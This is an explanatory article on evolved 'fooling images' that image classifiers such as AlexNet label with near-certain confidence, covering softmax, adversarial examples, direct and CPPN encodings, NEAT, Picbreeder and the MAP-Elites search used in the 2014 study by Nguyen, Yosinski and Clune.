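# Evolving images that fool neural networks, and the MAP-Elites search behind them

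## Classifiers, confidence and fooling images

A fooling image is a synthetic picture that an image classifier labels as a particular object with near certainty, although people do not recognise that object in it. One example, from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, is a pattern of wavy orange and blue lines. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, labelled it a starfish with at least 99.6% confidence. Other images from the study look like television static. AlexNet labelled one of these, reproduced in the magazine Nautilus, a cheetah, also with at least 99.6% confidence.

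Researchers find such images with a search program that repeatedly changes an image and keeps the changes that raise the classifier's score for a chosen class. The 2014 study used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which looks for a high-scoring image for every class at once. The results are relevant to how far people can trust a classifier's confidence and how its way of telling objects apart differs from a person's. Both questions depend on what a confidence score such as 99.6% measures.

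### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns a class. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, the size AlexNet accepts, is a list of 154,587 numbers, three for each pixel. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write the function as $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \{1, 2, \dots, k\}$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $k$ the number of classes. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant to each sum, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the known labels of many example images and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the error.

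Two datasets and two networks come up constantly in this literature. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels. LeNet is a small, early network for reading such digits, and the copy that Nguyen and colleagues tested misclassified 0.94% of them. The 2012 version of ImageNet that they used has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet showed in that year's ImageNet competition how far deep learning could outdo older methods. The copy in the 2014 study still ranked a wrong class first for 42.6% of test photographs.

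The last layer of such a network produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ is the confidence in that class. Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to 1. The outputs are usually interpreted as the probability of each label given the image, as in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013).

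Suppose a classifier has three classes and an image produces the logits 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 407.1, so the first class gets 403.4/407.1, or 99.1%. If another image produces −4, −9 and −10, each 10 lower, the first class still gets 99.1%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because subtracting the same number from every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

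Confidence therefore measures the lead of one class over its rivals. An image that scores badly on every class can still get 99.1% confidence if it scores less badly on one than on the others. The probabilities of the listed classes must add up to 1, so the classifier can't answer "none of these" unless the designer adds an output for it.

The lead required for a given confidence grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and every other logit at 0, the confidence in the remaining class is $e^z/(e^z + 999)$. At $z = 0$ this is 0.1%. Reaching 99% takes a logit of about 11.5, and reaching 99.99% takes about 16.1. For a ten-class digit reader these logits are 6.8 and 11.4, so the same percentage requires a larger lead in AlexNet than in LeNet. Near 100%, each tenfold cut in the leftover probability takes another 2.3 units of logit. If two classes tie for first place, neither can pass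 50%, however high their logits are.

### What counts as a fooling image

A fooling image is a synthetic image that people do not recognise as the target class but to which a classifier assigns that class with high confidence. The target class is the one whose confidence the search tries to raise. There is no agreed threshold for high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues mostly reported images above 99% or 99.99%, but used 90% in a test that averaged three networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, counted anything above 50%. Success rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the thresholds match.

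The term "adversarial example" came a year earlier, and it names something else. Szegedy and colleagues started from an image that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a wrong label $l$, they sought the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

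where the last condition keeps every pixel value within its legal range. Exact solutions are hard to compute, so they settled for approximate ones. These were good enough: AlexNet labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a viewer could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. The definition has barely moved since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

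A fooling image has no original to stay close to, so the size of the change is irrelevant. The error is also the opposite of the one in an adversarial example, where the network misses an object that a person recognises. In a fooling image, the network detects an object that a person does not see. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, call these false positive and false negative attacks respectively, with fooling images as the false positives, and their table of attack methods lists only the 2014 study as a false positive attack. They still class it under adversarial examples in a broad sense, and the terms are still used loosely. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) says that "adversarial" has no precise definition, and uses "fooling images" and "rubbish class examples" as two names for one kind of input.

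"Rubbish class" is an older term than "fooling image". Goodfellow and colleagues use it for degenerate inputs that a person would put in none of the training categories, and they credit the 2014 study with reviving the idea under a new name. The two terms overlap heavily, but a patch of static is a rubbish class example however a classifier responds to it. It isn't a fooling image if the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the classes, which is the response Goodfellow and colleagues would prefer.

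In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, the classifiers seldom responded that way. The researchers gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST. It assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes. Random noise fooled the network without any search, but it cannot be relied on to produce a chosen class, since 45.3% of the false positives were classified as a 5 and none as an 8. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to make a classifier choose a particular wrong class, which is what the evolutionary work attempted.

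The condition about people is the least clear-cut part of the definition. In the 2014 study, an image labelled "remote control" contains a grid of button-like shapes, and one labelled "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues write that people would not come up with the labels themselves, but that once told a label, they can often begin to see why the network chose it. Their examples of images that are recognisable once the viewer knows the class include a bagel, a strawberry and a computer keyboard.

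Whether the remote control is a fooling image depends on what the viewer is asked. It probably is one if the question is "What is this?", but may not be if the question is "Could this be a remote control?" The open question seems the better test, since the classifier isn't given the answer beforehand either. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the classifier chooses from a fixed list of 1,000 classes and the viewer has no list. Having the viewer choose from the same list would be a compromise between the two questions. Some images will be borderline on any of these tests, but a patch of static is a much clearer case of a fooling image than a grid of buttons.

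### Searching by evolution

The vocabulary of evolutionary algorithms comes from biology. A genome is the stored description of a candidate, in this case an image, and the simplest genome is a list of the image's pixel values. A mutation is a random change to the genome. Fitness is a candidate's score, which for fooling images is the classifier's confidence in the target class. Selection means keeping the fitter candidates and discarding the rest. The current candidates form the population, and one round of mutation, scoring and selection is a generation. Some algorithms also use crossover, which mixes the genomes of two parents.

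To evolve a "starfish", such an algorithm could start with random static that the network scores at, say, 0.1% for that class. It changes some pixels and runs the new image through the network. It keeps the new image if the score has risen, perhaps to 0.12%, and returns to the old one if the score has fallen. Thousands of repetitions can raise the score substantially, and the algorithm needs no information about why a change helped.

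The same procedure can produce adversarial examples if it starts from a photograph. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used evolution to change a single pixel. Each candidate's genome has five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. They used differential evolution, a type of evolutionary algorithm, with a population of 400 candidates. In each generation, the algorithm creates 400 children by combining the numbers of randomly chosen candidates, and each child replaces its parent only if it is fitter. A run lasts at most 100 generations.

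On a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, altering one pixel changed the label of between 63.5% and 72.9% of images, depending on the network. These rates are somewhat inflated, because this version includes blurred and otherwise degraded pictures, and Su and colleagues also counted pictures that the network had misclassified from the start. On the original test set, with correctly classified pictures only, the range fell to between 22.6% and 35.2%. On AlexNet with ImageNet photographs, the rate was 16.04%, and the network's average confidence in the wrong class was only 22.91%. A related attack, in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), changes five pixels but keeps each change small, averaging 19.39 per colour channel.

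In all these cases, a person looking at the result still sees the original dog or ship. So whether an image is a fooling image does not depend on whether evolution produced it.

The alternative to evolution is to follow the gradient. Someone who has the network's weights can compute, for every pixel at once, how much a small change would raise the confidence in the target class, and then adjust the whole image accordingly. Yuan and colleagues call attacks with full knowledge of the network white-box. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs. Evolution is a black-box method, though it normally needs the probabilities, because the winning label alone would not reveal a rise in a score from 0.1% to 0.12%. It also needs many queries. Su and colleagues needed on average between 12,400 and 25,600 evaluations for a successful one-pixel attack. But the method works on networks whose weights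 are secret or whose gradients are hard to calculate.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the evolutionary search was "overkill", "or perhaps only needed on ImageNet". They took random noise, added one gradient step towards a chosen class, and on CIFAR-10 reached the 50% confidence threshold for that class in 75.3% of attempts on average. Airplanes were the hardest class, at 24.7%, but a failed attempt can be repeated with fresh noise. They conceded that their method might work less well with more classes. But Nguyen and colleagues had already tried many-step gradient ascent on ImageNet and obtained mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence. Evolution is therefore not the only way to fool a classifier, even on ImageNet, but it needs no access to the network's weights and produces a visibly different kind of image.

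### The aim of the 2014 study

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune did not originally plan to fool a network. They write in their paper's discussion that "we had hoped the resultant images would be recognizable". They released the paper in December 2014, and it appeared at the CVPR computer vision conference the following year. Clune directed the Evolving Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Wyoming, where Nguyen was a doctoral student, and Yosinski was a doctoral candidate at Cornell, according to NVIDIA's interview with the three, *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*.

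Nguyen and colleagues had reason to hope that evolution could produce recognisable pictures. On a website called Picbreeder, visitors had for years evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked, which became the parents of the next generation. Some of the results clearly resembled objects, and when the researchers showed a selection to a network trained on ImageNet, its first label often matched the name the human breeder had chosen. If a network could replace the human visitors, it might steer the search towards such pictures automatically.

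The search produced varied, high-scoring images that were mostly unrecognisable. It would not have been surprising if it had failed, either by stalling at low scores or by finding nearly the same image for every class, since Szegedy and colleagues had shown that an invisible change is enough to switch a label. The fitness function rewarded only confidence, so being recognisable to people did not raise an image's score. Which images the search could reach depended on how the program stored and altered them.

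## How an image is encoded and mutated

An evolutionary algorithm alters an image by mutating its genome, which a fixed procedure turns into the pixels that the classifier scores. The encoding is the genome's format together with this procedure. Two encodings may both be able to represent the same image, but a random mutation will change it quite differently in each. The encoding therefore determines which images are one mutation away from the current one, and which images a search can reach by small steps that each raise the score.

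Nguyen and colleagues used two encodings. The direct encoding stores every pixel value separately, and its images look like static. The other stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Its images are made up of stripes, grids and curves. Both encodings used the same fitness function, so the difference in appearance comes from the encoding.

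### One number for every pixel value

For MNIST, a directly encoded genome is a list of 784 whole numbers from 0 to 255, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28 by 28 grid. For ImageNet, it is a list of 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel in a 256 by 256 grid. The three numbers give the pixel's hue (its place on the colour wheel), saturation (how strong the colour is) and value (how bright it is). These images are slightly larger than AlexNet's input, so the program took ten crops of 227 by 227 pixels from each, five of them mirrored, and averaged AlexNet's confidence across the crops.

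Each number starts at a random level from 0 to 255, with every level equally likely, so the first images look like static. To produce a child, the program copies a parent and selects each number for change independently, with a probability called the mutation rate. It shifts the selected numbers by polynomial mutation, which makes small changes common and large ones rare.

*Improving NSGA-II with an Adaptive Mutation Operator* (2013) gives the child's value as $c = p + \delta\,\Delta_{max}$. Here $p$ is the parent's value, $\Delta_{max}$ is the largest permitted change, and $\delta$ is a random number between −1 and 1 with the probability density

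$$P(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta+1)(1-|\delta|)^{\eta}$$

The density is highest at 0 and falls to zero at both ends. To draw a value from it, the program takes a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\delta = \begin{cases} (2u)^{1/(\eta+1)} - 1 & \text{if } u < 0.5 \\ 1 - [2(1-u)]^{1/(\eta+1)} & \text{if } u \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Nguyen and colleagues set the "mutation strength", presumably $\eta$, to 15. The name is a little misleading, because a larger $\eta$ produces smaller changes, as *Hyperparameter and Neural Architecture Search via Evolutionary Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for the same formula.

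Suppose the largest permitted change is the full range of 255 levels. With $\eta = 15$, a draw of $u = 0.25$ gives $\delta = 0.5^{1/16} - 1$, about −0.042, so a pixel value of 100 falls to 89. A draw of $u = 0.9$ gives about 0.096 and raises it to 124. The average shift is 15 levels up or down. Fewer than 3% of shifts exceed 51 levels, a fifth of the range. Programs usually clip any result that falls outside the range.

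### The mutation schedule

The mutation rate starts at 0.1 and halves every 1,000 generations. An MNIST run lasted only 200 generations, so the rate never fell, and an average child differed from its parent in about 78 of its 784 numbers. The directly encoded ImageNet runs went on for 20,000 generations, long enough for the rate to fall almost to nothing. The expected number of changes per child in generation $g$ is

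$$196{,}608 \times 0.1 \times 2^{-\lfloor g/1000 \rfloor}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The table follows from this formula. Its last column is the probability that a child has no changes at all.

| From generation | Mutation rate | Numbers changed per child | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 19,661 | practically none |
| 5,000 | 0.0031 | 614 | practically none |
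| 10,000 | 0.000098 | 19 | practically none |
| 14,000 | 0.0000061 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 15,000 | 0.0000031 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 19,000 | 0.00000019 | 0.04 | 96% |

From generation 15,000, most children would be copies of their parents. A copy gets the same score as its parent, so it uses a query with no chance of improvement. If the number of children per generation stays constant, half of all changes occur in the first 1,000 generations and about 97% in the first 5,000.

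A falling mutation rate is reasonable in itself. Many changes suit an early search, when almost any static is as good as any other, but 19,661 random changes to an already high-scoring image would probably spoil it. *Class PM*, a documentation page for the evolutionary software library MOEA Framework, gives the usual advice for polynomial mutation, which is a rate that changes one number per child on average. In this schedule, the rate falls below that level at about generation 15,000 and keeps halving.

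These figures are calculated from the schedule in the 2014 paper, not measured in a run. The readme of the released program, GitHub's *Fooling Code*, gives no mutation settings to check them against. A real run would differ if, for instance, the program stopped lowering the rate at some minimum. If the program followed the published schedule, though, the number of generations overstates how much the direct encoding searched. On ImageNet, the direct encoding ran for four times as many generations as the CPPN encoding and still reached much lower confidence, but the last quarter of its run could have contributed very little.

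### Why the direct encoding stays close to static

Every possible image of 256 by 256 pixels, including every photograph of a starfish at that size, has a direct genome. The number of possible genomes has more than 473,000 digits. The encoding can therefore represent recognisable pictures, but it is hard to reach one from static by changing single numbers independently.

Suppose a dark patch of 10 by 10 pixels would help the search. Creating it would require lowering 100 brightness numbers. Even at the initial mutation rate of 0.1, the probability that a single child has changes in all 100 is $0.1^{100}$, or one in $10^{100}$, and every change would also have to be a decrease. The patch could still form gradually, but only if darkening a few of its pixels already raised the classifier's confidence. Even then, a smooth patch would have no advantage over speckle with the same score.

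In images of real objects, neighbouring pixels mostly resemble each other. A direct genome doesn't link a pixel to its neighbours, so the children of a noisy image are noisy too, and the search finds higher-scoring images that still look like static.

### A network that draws the image

A CPPN links the pixels because one small set of numbers determines all of them. For each pixel, the program feeds the network the horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$. The network returns one grey level for an MNIST image, or a hue, saturation and value for an ImageNet image. The genome describes the network, so its length does not depend on the number of pixels.

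As in a classifier, each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function to the sum, but the nodes in a CPPN can have different functions, which shape the image. Nguyen and colleagues allowed four: linear, which passes the sum on and gives a steady gradient; sigmoid, which gives a soft step from dark to light; Gaussian, which gives a bump that falls away equally on both sides; and sine, which gives a wave. Evolution determines the functions, weights and connections.

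A CPPN with two hidden nodes, meaning nodes between the inputs and the output, is small enough to calculate by hand. Let $x$ and $y$ each run from −1 to 1, with the centre of the image at 0. The first hidden node is a Gaussian that receives $x$ with a weight of 2, and the second is a sine that receives $y$ with a weight of $2\pi$:

$$G = e^{-(2x)^2} \qquad S = \sin(2\pi y)$$

A linear output node combines them into a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

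$$b = 0.5\,G + 0.25\,S + 0.25$$

At the pixel $x = 0.5$, $y = 0.25$, the Gaussian node receives 1 and returns $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. The sine node receives $\pi/2$ and returns 1. The brightness is 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.68. At $x = -0.5$ with the same $y$, the Gaussian node receives −1, but squaring removes the minus sign, so the brightness is again 0.68. The following grid shows the brightness of twenty pixels calculated this way.

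| | x = −1 | x = −0.5 | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 0.75** | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| **y = 0.25** | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| **y = −0.25** | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| **y = −0.75** | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Each row is symmetric because the Gaussian gives $x$ and $-x$ the same value. The rows alternate because the sine repeats whenever $y$ increases by 1. On a full 256 by 256 pixel grid, the result is a pale vertical band crossed by two bright horizontal stripes.

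If a mutation doubles the weight on $y$, the two stripes become four. This changes one number in the genome but alters the brightness of nearly all 65,536 pixels, and the image stays symmetrical. A new connection from $x$ straight to the output would make one side a little lighter than the other, so the symmetry would be only approximate, as in most faces and animals.

This is an indirect encoding, since the genome contains rules for producing the image instead of the image itself. A dark patch or a row of identical buttons may take one or two mutations, where the direct encoding would need many. Changing one pixel without changing its neighbours is easy with the direct encoding but difficult with a CPPN. So is producing random static, which has no pattern to exploit, so a CPPN would need an enormous network to draw it.

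### Growing the network with NEAT

The CPPNs in the 2014 study started with no hidden nodes and gained them over time. This practice comes from NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method for evolving a network's structure along with its weights.

A CPPN without hidden nodes can draw gradients, bands or straight stripes at any angle, but no curves. Each output is a single function of one weighted sum of $x$ and $y$, and that sum is constant along parallel straight lines. A hidden sine node that takes $x$ and feeds into a striped output would bend the stripes into waves. The wavy lines in the evolved starfish therefore needed at least one hidden node.

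Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) argued in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* that starting with small networks is more efficient, because every extra connection adds a weight to search over. A population of random networks begins with many nodes and connections that have not been shown to be useful, and unless the fitness function penalises size, there is no pressure to remove them. Their method, NEAT, begins with few weights and adds structure by mutation, so extra parts survive only in networks that compete successfully under selection. A later NEAT paper, *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, adds that building on a simpler solution is likely to preserve what that solution could already do.

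One problem that growth creates is how to cross networks with different structures. Three hidden nodes A, B and C can appear in a genome in six different orders without changing what the network computes. If the program crosses the order A, B, C with the order C, B, A, a child can end up with C, B, C and lose a third of the information. NEAT records the historical origin of each gene so it can line up matching genes before crossing them.

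The other problem is that a new node or connection usually lowers a network's fitness until evolution has adjusted the weights around it. NEAT groups similar networks into species whose members share their fitness, which gives a new structure time to improve before it competes with the whole population.

These two devices were less useful in the fooling experiments. Nguyen and colleagues describe a search that picks one organism and mutates it, without crossing two parents. A child with a new node survives only if it beats the best score so far for some class. NEAT's most important contribution was probably its progression from simple patterns to complicated ones.

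NEAT's genome encodes a network directly, listing every node and connection. Stanley and Miikkulainen decided against an indirect encoding because it can "bias the search in unpredictable ways". Researchers who use CPPNs to draw images want a bias, provided that it favours the kinds of regularity that real objects have. Symmetry and repetition are plausible candidates, but experiments are needed to show whether they lead to pictures of recognisable things.

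### What Picbreeder shows about CPPNs

The evidence that they can comes from Picbreeder, a website that used CPPNs and NEAT to let people breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how visitors published images they were satisfied with. Other visitors could then branch from a published image, continuing its evolution instead of starting afresh.

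Branching got round the main limit on breeding images by hand, which is boredom. A single user normally gives up after 10 to 20 generations, too few for a complicated picture. By 2011, Picbreeder's users had published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations. That averages about 20 generations per image, but an image at the end of a long chain of branches had many more behind it. The site had received almost 90,000 visits, although most visitors showed little interest in breeding anything. Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, later reported in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that it had almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years.

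Nguyen and colleagues treat the matches between the breeders' titles and the classifier's labels as an existence proof that evolution with CPPNs can produce images that both people and networks recognise. The matches do prove this, but they are selected examples, so they do not show how common such images are or that CPPNs can draw all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A recognisable Japanese spaniel, for example, may be much harder to draw than a recognisable face.

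The encodings also differed slightly. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human visitors, and gives its networks a third input, the distance from the centre of the image. This makes round shapes such as eyes and wheels easy to draw. Nguyen and colleagues mention only $x$ and $y$ as inputs. A network can approximate a circle from those two, but it needs more nodes.

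Picbreeder's users also had the advantage of not having to decide in advance what to breed. Earle and colleagues show that one human-bred car descended from a face, by way of an eye and then a frog. Someone trying to breed a car from the outset would have had no obvious reason to keep the face. Earle and colleagues also report that evolution towards a single target fails even when the target is an existing Picbreeder image, which a CPPN can certainly draw. Gradient descent on a network with a fixed structure does work well. So an image can lie within the range of an encoding and still be very hard to reach by selecting for resemblance to it.

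Two things could therefore explain why a confidence-driven search with CPPNs produced mostly unrecognisable images. The search may have been unable to reach recognisable ones, or the classifier's score may not have favoured them. The first probably played some part, given the record of single-target evolution. But a search that failed only because it couldn't reach better images should end with low scores, and many of the CPPN images reached 99.99% confidence. A recognisable picture of the same object could improve on that score by at most 0.01 percentage points. The encoding cannot explain why the classifier gave unrecognisable patterns such high scores.

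## How MAP-Elites searches for all classes at once

The search algorithm determines which images the program mutates and which it keeps, while the effect of each mutation depends on the encoding. Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". A phenotype is whatever a genome produces, in this case a picture, and an elite is the best one found of its kind. In their version, one image can occupy several places in the archive at once, whereas the standard algorithm allows each solution only one.

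### Standard MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains the algorithm with the example of designing a robot. The user chooses a performance function, which gives every design a score, such as its speed. The user also chooses a feature descriptor, which returns the properties in which the designs should differ, such as height and weight. Dividing each property into ranges produces a grid of cells. Ten ranges of height and ten of weight make 100 cells, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot in each.

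```
archive = empty
repeat I times:
    if the program has made fewer than G solutions:
        x = a random genome
    else:
        parent = the genome in a randomly chosen filled cell
        x = a mutated copy of parent
    b = feature descriptor of x       (which cell x belongs to)
    p = performance of x              (how good x is)
    if cell b is empty, or its champion performs worse than p:
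        x becomes the champion of cell b
return archive
```

Here $G$ is the number of initial random solutions and $I$ is the total number of evaluations. Every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent, no matter how good its champion is.

Suppose one cell covers robots that are 1.0 to 1.2 metres tall and weigh 40 to 50 kilograms, and its champion runs at 2.0 metres per second. The program mutates this champion. If the child is 1.1 metres tall, weighs 45 kilograms and runs at 2.2 metres per second, it replaces its parent. If the child instead weighs 52 kilograms and runs at 0.4 metres per second, it belongs to the next cell, so it doesn't compete with its parent. The program keeps it if that cell is empty, even though it is slow, and discards it if the cell already has a faster robot.

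The program can't pick an empty cell and make a robot for it, because it has to build or simulate a design to measure its height and weight. Some cells may never be filled, which Mouret and Clune say can happen either because no robot can have that height and weight or because the search never finds one that does.

### How it differs from earlier searches

An ordinary optimiser would discard the slow, heavy robot because it compares every design with the best ones so far. This works well if a series of small improvements leads to the best solution, but if the path to a better design passes through worse ones, the search stops at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Researchers call such problems deceptive.

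Novelty Search, a forerunner of MAP-Elites, ignores performance when selecting solutions. It rewards a solution for having features far from those of earlier solutions, and stops when one happens to solve the problem. On some deceptive problems, it outperforms a search that selects for performance. But according to Mouret and Clune, it does not work well when the feature space is very large. In an image search that used raw pixel values as features, for example, almost every new patch of static would count as novel.

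Novelty Search with Local Competition brings back performance as an objective, but compares each solution only with its 15 nearest neighbours in the feature space. Its other objective is to be far from those neighbours. It compares performance locally because some kinds of solution can never match others. Mouret and Clune repeat an analogy from the method's inventors, that a speed contest among butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers does little to produce the fastest butterfly.

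MAP-Elites has the same aim but replaces the neighbours with fixed cells, so a solution's rivals don't change as the rest of the population moves around. It also needs less computation because it looks up one champion instead of measuring distances to other solutions. Because the archive is the whole population, the search cannot leave a region, lose what it found there and return to it later, which can happen in Novelty Search.

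Mouret and Clune compared the methods on small neural networks that had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The features were a network's connection cost and its modularity, or how far it divides into separate parts. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better champions than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, or Novelty Search with Local Competition. It also found the best single network, which was the conventional algorithm's only objective. These results come from a preliminary draft, and Mouret and Clune said they would redo all the experiments before final publication.

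### One cell for every class

In the fooling experiments, each class is a cell. There is no feature descriptor to assign an image to one of them. The classifier returns a confidence for every class, and the image competes in every cell:

```
p = the classifier's confidences for image x     (one query)
for each class c:
    if p[c] is higher than the confidence of c's champion:
        x becomes the champion of c
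```

The search selects and mutates parents as before. Unlike in standard MAP-Elites, each cell has its own performance function instead of sharing one with all the others, and an image can take any number of cells, including none, instead of at most one. The closest equivalent in standard MAP-Elites would assign each image to the class with the highest confidence and let it compete only there.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, whose champions have confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. The program picks image 1, the starfish champion, as a parent and produces image 4. Later it picks image 4 as a parent and produces image 5.

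| | Starfish | Baseball | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions at the start | 0.40 (image 1) | 0.30 (image 2) | 0.50 (image 3) |
| Scores of image 4, child of image 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Champions after image 4 | 0.60 (image 4) | 0.35 (image 4) | 0.50 (image 3) |
| Scores of image 5, child of image 4 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Champions after image 5 | 0.60 (image 4) | 0.85 (image 5) | 0.50 (image 3) |

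Image 4 beats the starfish and baseball champions and takes both cells. Under the standard rule, it would have taken only the starfish cell, and image 2 would have remained the baseball champion. Image 5 could still have appeared, because image 4 would have been in the archive either way. But if the program picks parents by cell, an image that holds two cells is twice as likely to be picked as the next parent as an image that holds one.

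### Goal switching

Image 4 became the baseball champion although its parent was the starfish champion. This is goal switching, in which a descendant of one class's champion becomes the champion of another class.

Image 1 can't have scored above 0.30 for baseball, or it would have held that cell too. A search for baseballs alone would have had no basis for choosing image 1 over image 2, so it would probably have missed the path through image 4 to image 5. Researchers call an intermediate such as image 1 a stepping stone. Another example is the face on Picbreeder from which a car descended, though people chose the parents there.

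Mouret and Clune looked for the same pattern in their retina experiment. Most champions had parents from their own region of the grid, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. But when Mouret and Clune traced four randomly chosen champions back to the start, the lineages often followed long paths through many regions. A lineage can therefore cross much of the grid through a series of fairly short steps.

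Programs may count goal switches differently, so their counts may not be fully comparable. Researchers at the University of Oslo (2024), who applied the class-per-cell method to sounds, count a switch when a new class champion is the child of another class's champion. Image 5 is a borderline case because its parent, image 4, held both the starfish and the baseball cells. A program might count a switch if it drew image 4 from the starfish cell but not if it drew it from the baseball cell.

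### What softmax does to the archive

The confidences for an image add up to 100%, so at most one class can exceed 50%, at most ten can reach 10%, and at most 100 can reach 1%. One image can therefore hold many cells only while the champions' scores are low. The first image that the program evaluates takes all 1,000 cells, because they are empty. If every champion later exceeds 50%, the archive must contain 1,000 different images, although some of them could differ very little.

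The sum also makes goal switching harder as the search goes on. Suppose the starfish champion has a confidence of 0.99 for starfish and the remaining 0.01 for baseball. Early in the search, the baseball champion may have a confidence of only 0.02, so a child of the starfish champion can replace it by slightly more than doubling baseball's share. If the baseball champion has reached 0.90, the child needs a much larger change. Baseball's logit has to go from 4.6 below starfish's to at least 2.2 above it, a shift of 6.8. A single mutation might do this, but presumably rarely.

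Closely related classes are also difficult. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that evolution may have trouble finding an image that scores high for a Japanese spaniel but low for a Blenheim spaniel, and softmax gives high confidence in one only if the other scores low. An image that suits ten breeds equally well could get 0.099 for each. It would then score below 0.10 in every cell, even though the classifier assigned 99% of its probability to dogs.

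One way around this is to add cells for broader categories. Lehman, Risi and Clune did this in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, where they used the 1,000-class archive to evolve three-dimensional objects. A classifier judged each object from six rendered views. The score in a general cell such as "dog" is the sum of the classifier's confidences for all the classes beneath it. The image that suits ten breeds would score 0.99 there, and the program could keep it as a parent for images of specific breeds.

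Lehman and colleagues also changed how the program picks parents, so that it spends less time on unproductive cells. Each cell has a counter that starts at 10, and its chance of supplying the next parent is in proportion to that counter, so a cell at 5 is half as likely to be picked as one at 10. The counter falls by one whenever a child of the cell's champion fails to take any cell. When a child does take cells, their counters and that of its parent's cell go back to 10.

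### Classes as tasks

Lehman and colleagues describe the 1,000 classes as 1,000 related problems, in which the best solution to one can be a stepping stone to another. In 2020, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Glenn Maguire gave this idea a general form, Multi-task MAP-Elites, in which each cell stands for a task. The performance function $f(x, t)$ depends on both the solution $x$ and the task $t$, and the aim is to find the best solution for every task:

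$$x_t^* = \arg\max_x f(x, t) \quad \text{for every task } t$$

The fooling search fits this description if the tasks are classes and $f(x, c)$ is the classifier's confidence that image $x$ belongs to class $c$. The main difference is how much computation it takes to test a solution on every task. If the tasks are robots with legs of different lengths, for example, testing a gait on another robot means running another simulation. Multi-task MAP-Elites therefore tests each new solution on only one task. A classifier returns scores for all 1,000 classes in one query, so comparing an image with every champion takes no extra queries.

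### The query budget

At 400 children per generation, the 5,000 generations of a CPPN run on ImageNet take

$$400 \times 5{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000$$

queries, or 2,000 per class. At the same rate, the 20,000 generations of the direct encoding take 8 million queries, or 8,000 per class. If each query averages ten crops, AlexNet has to process ten times as many inputs, which makes 20 million for the CPPN run.

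The search averages 2,000 queries per class, less than a sixth of what Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack needed for each success. But this average understates how many images are tried for each class, because each of the 2 million images competes for every cell. If the program chooses parents evenly, about 2,000 of the challengers for the starfish cell are children of starfish champions, and the other 1,998,000 are children of champions of other classes.

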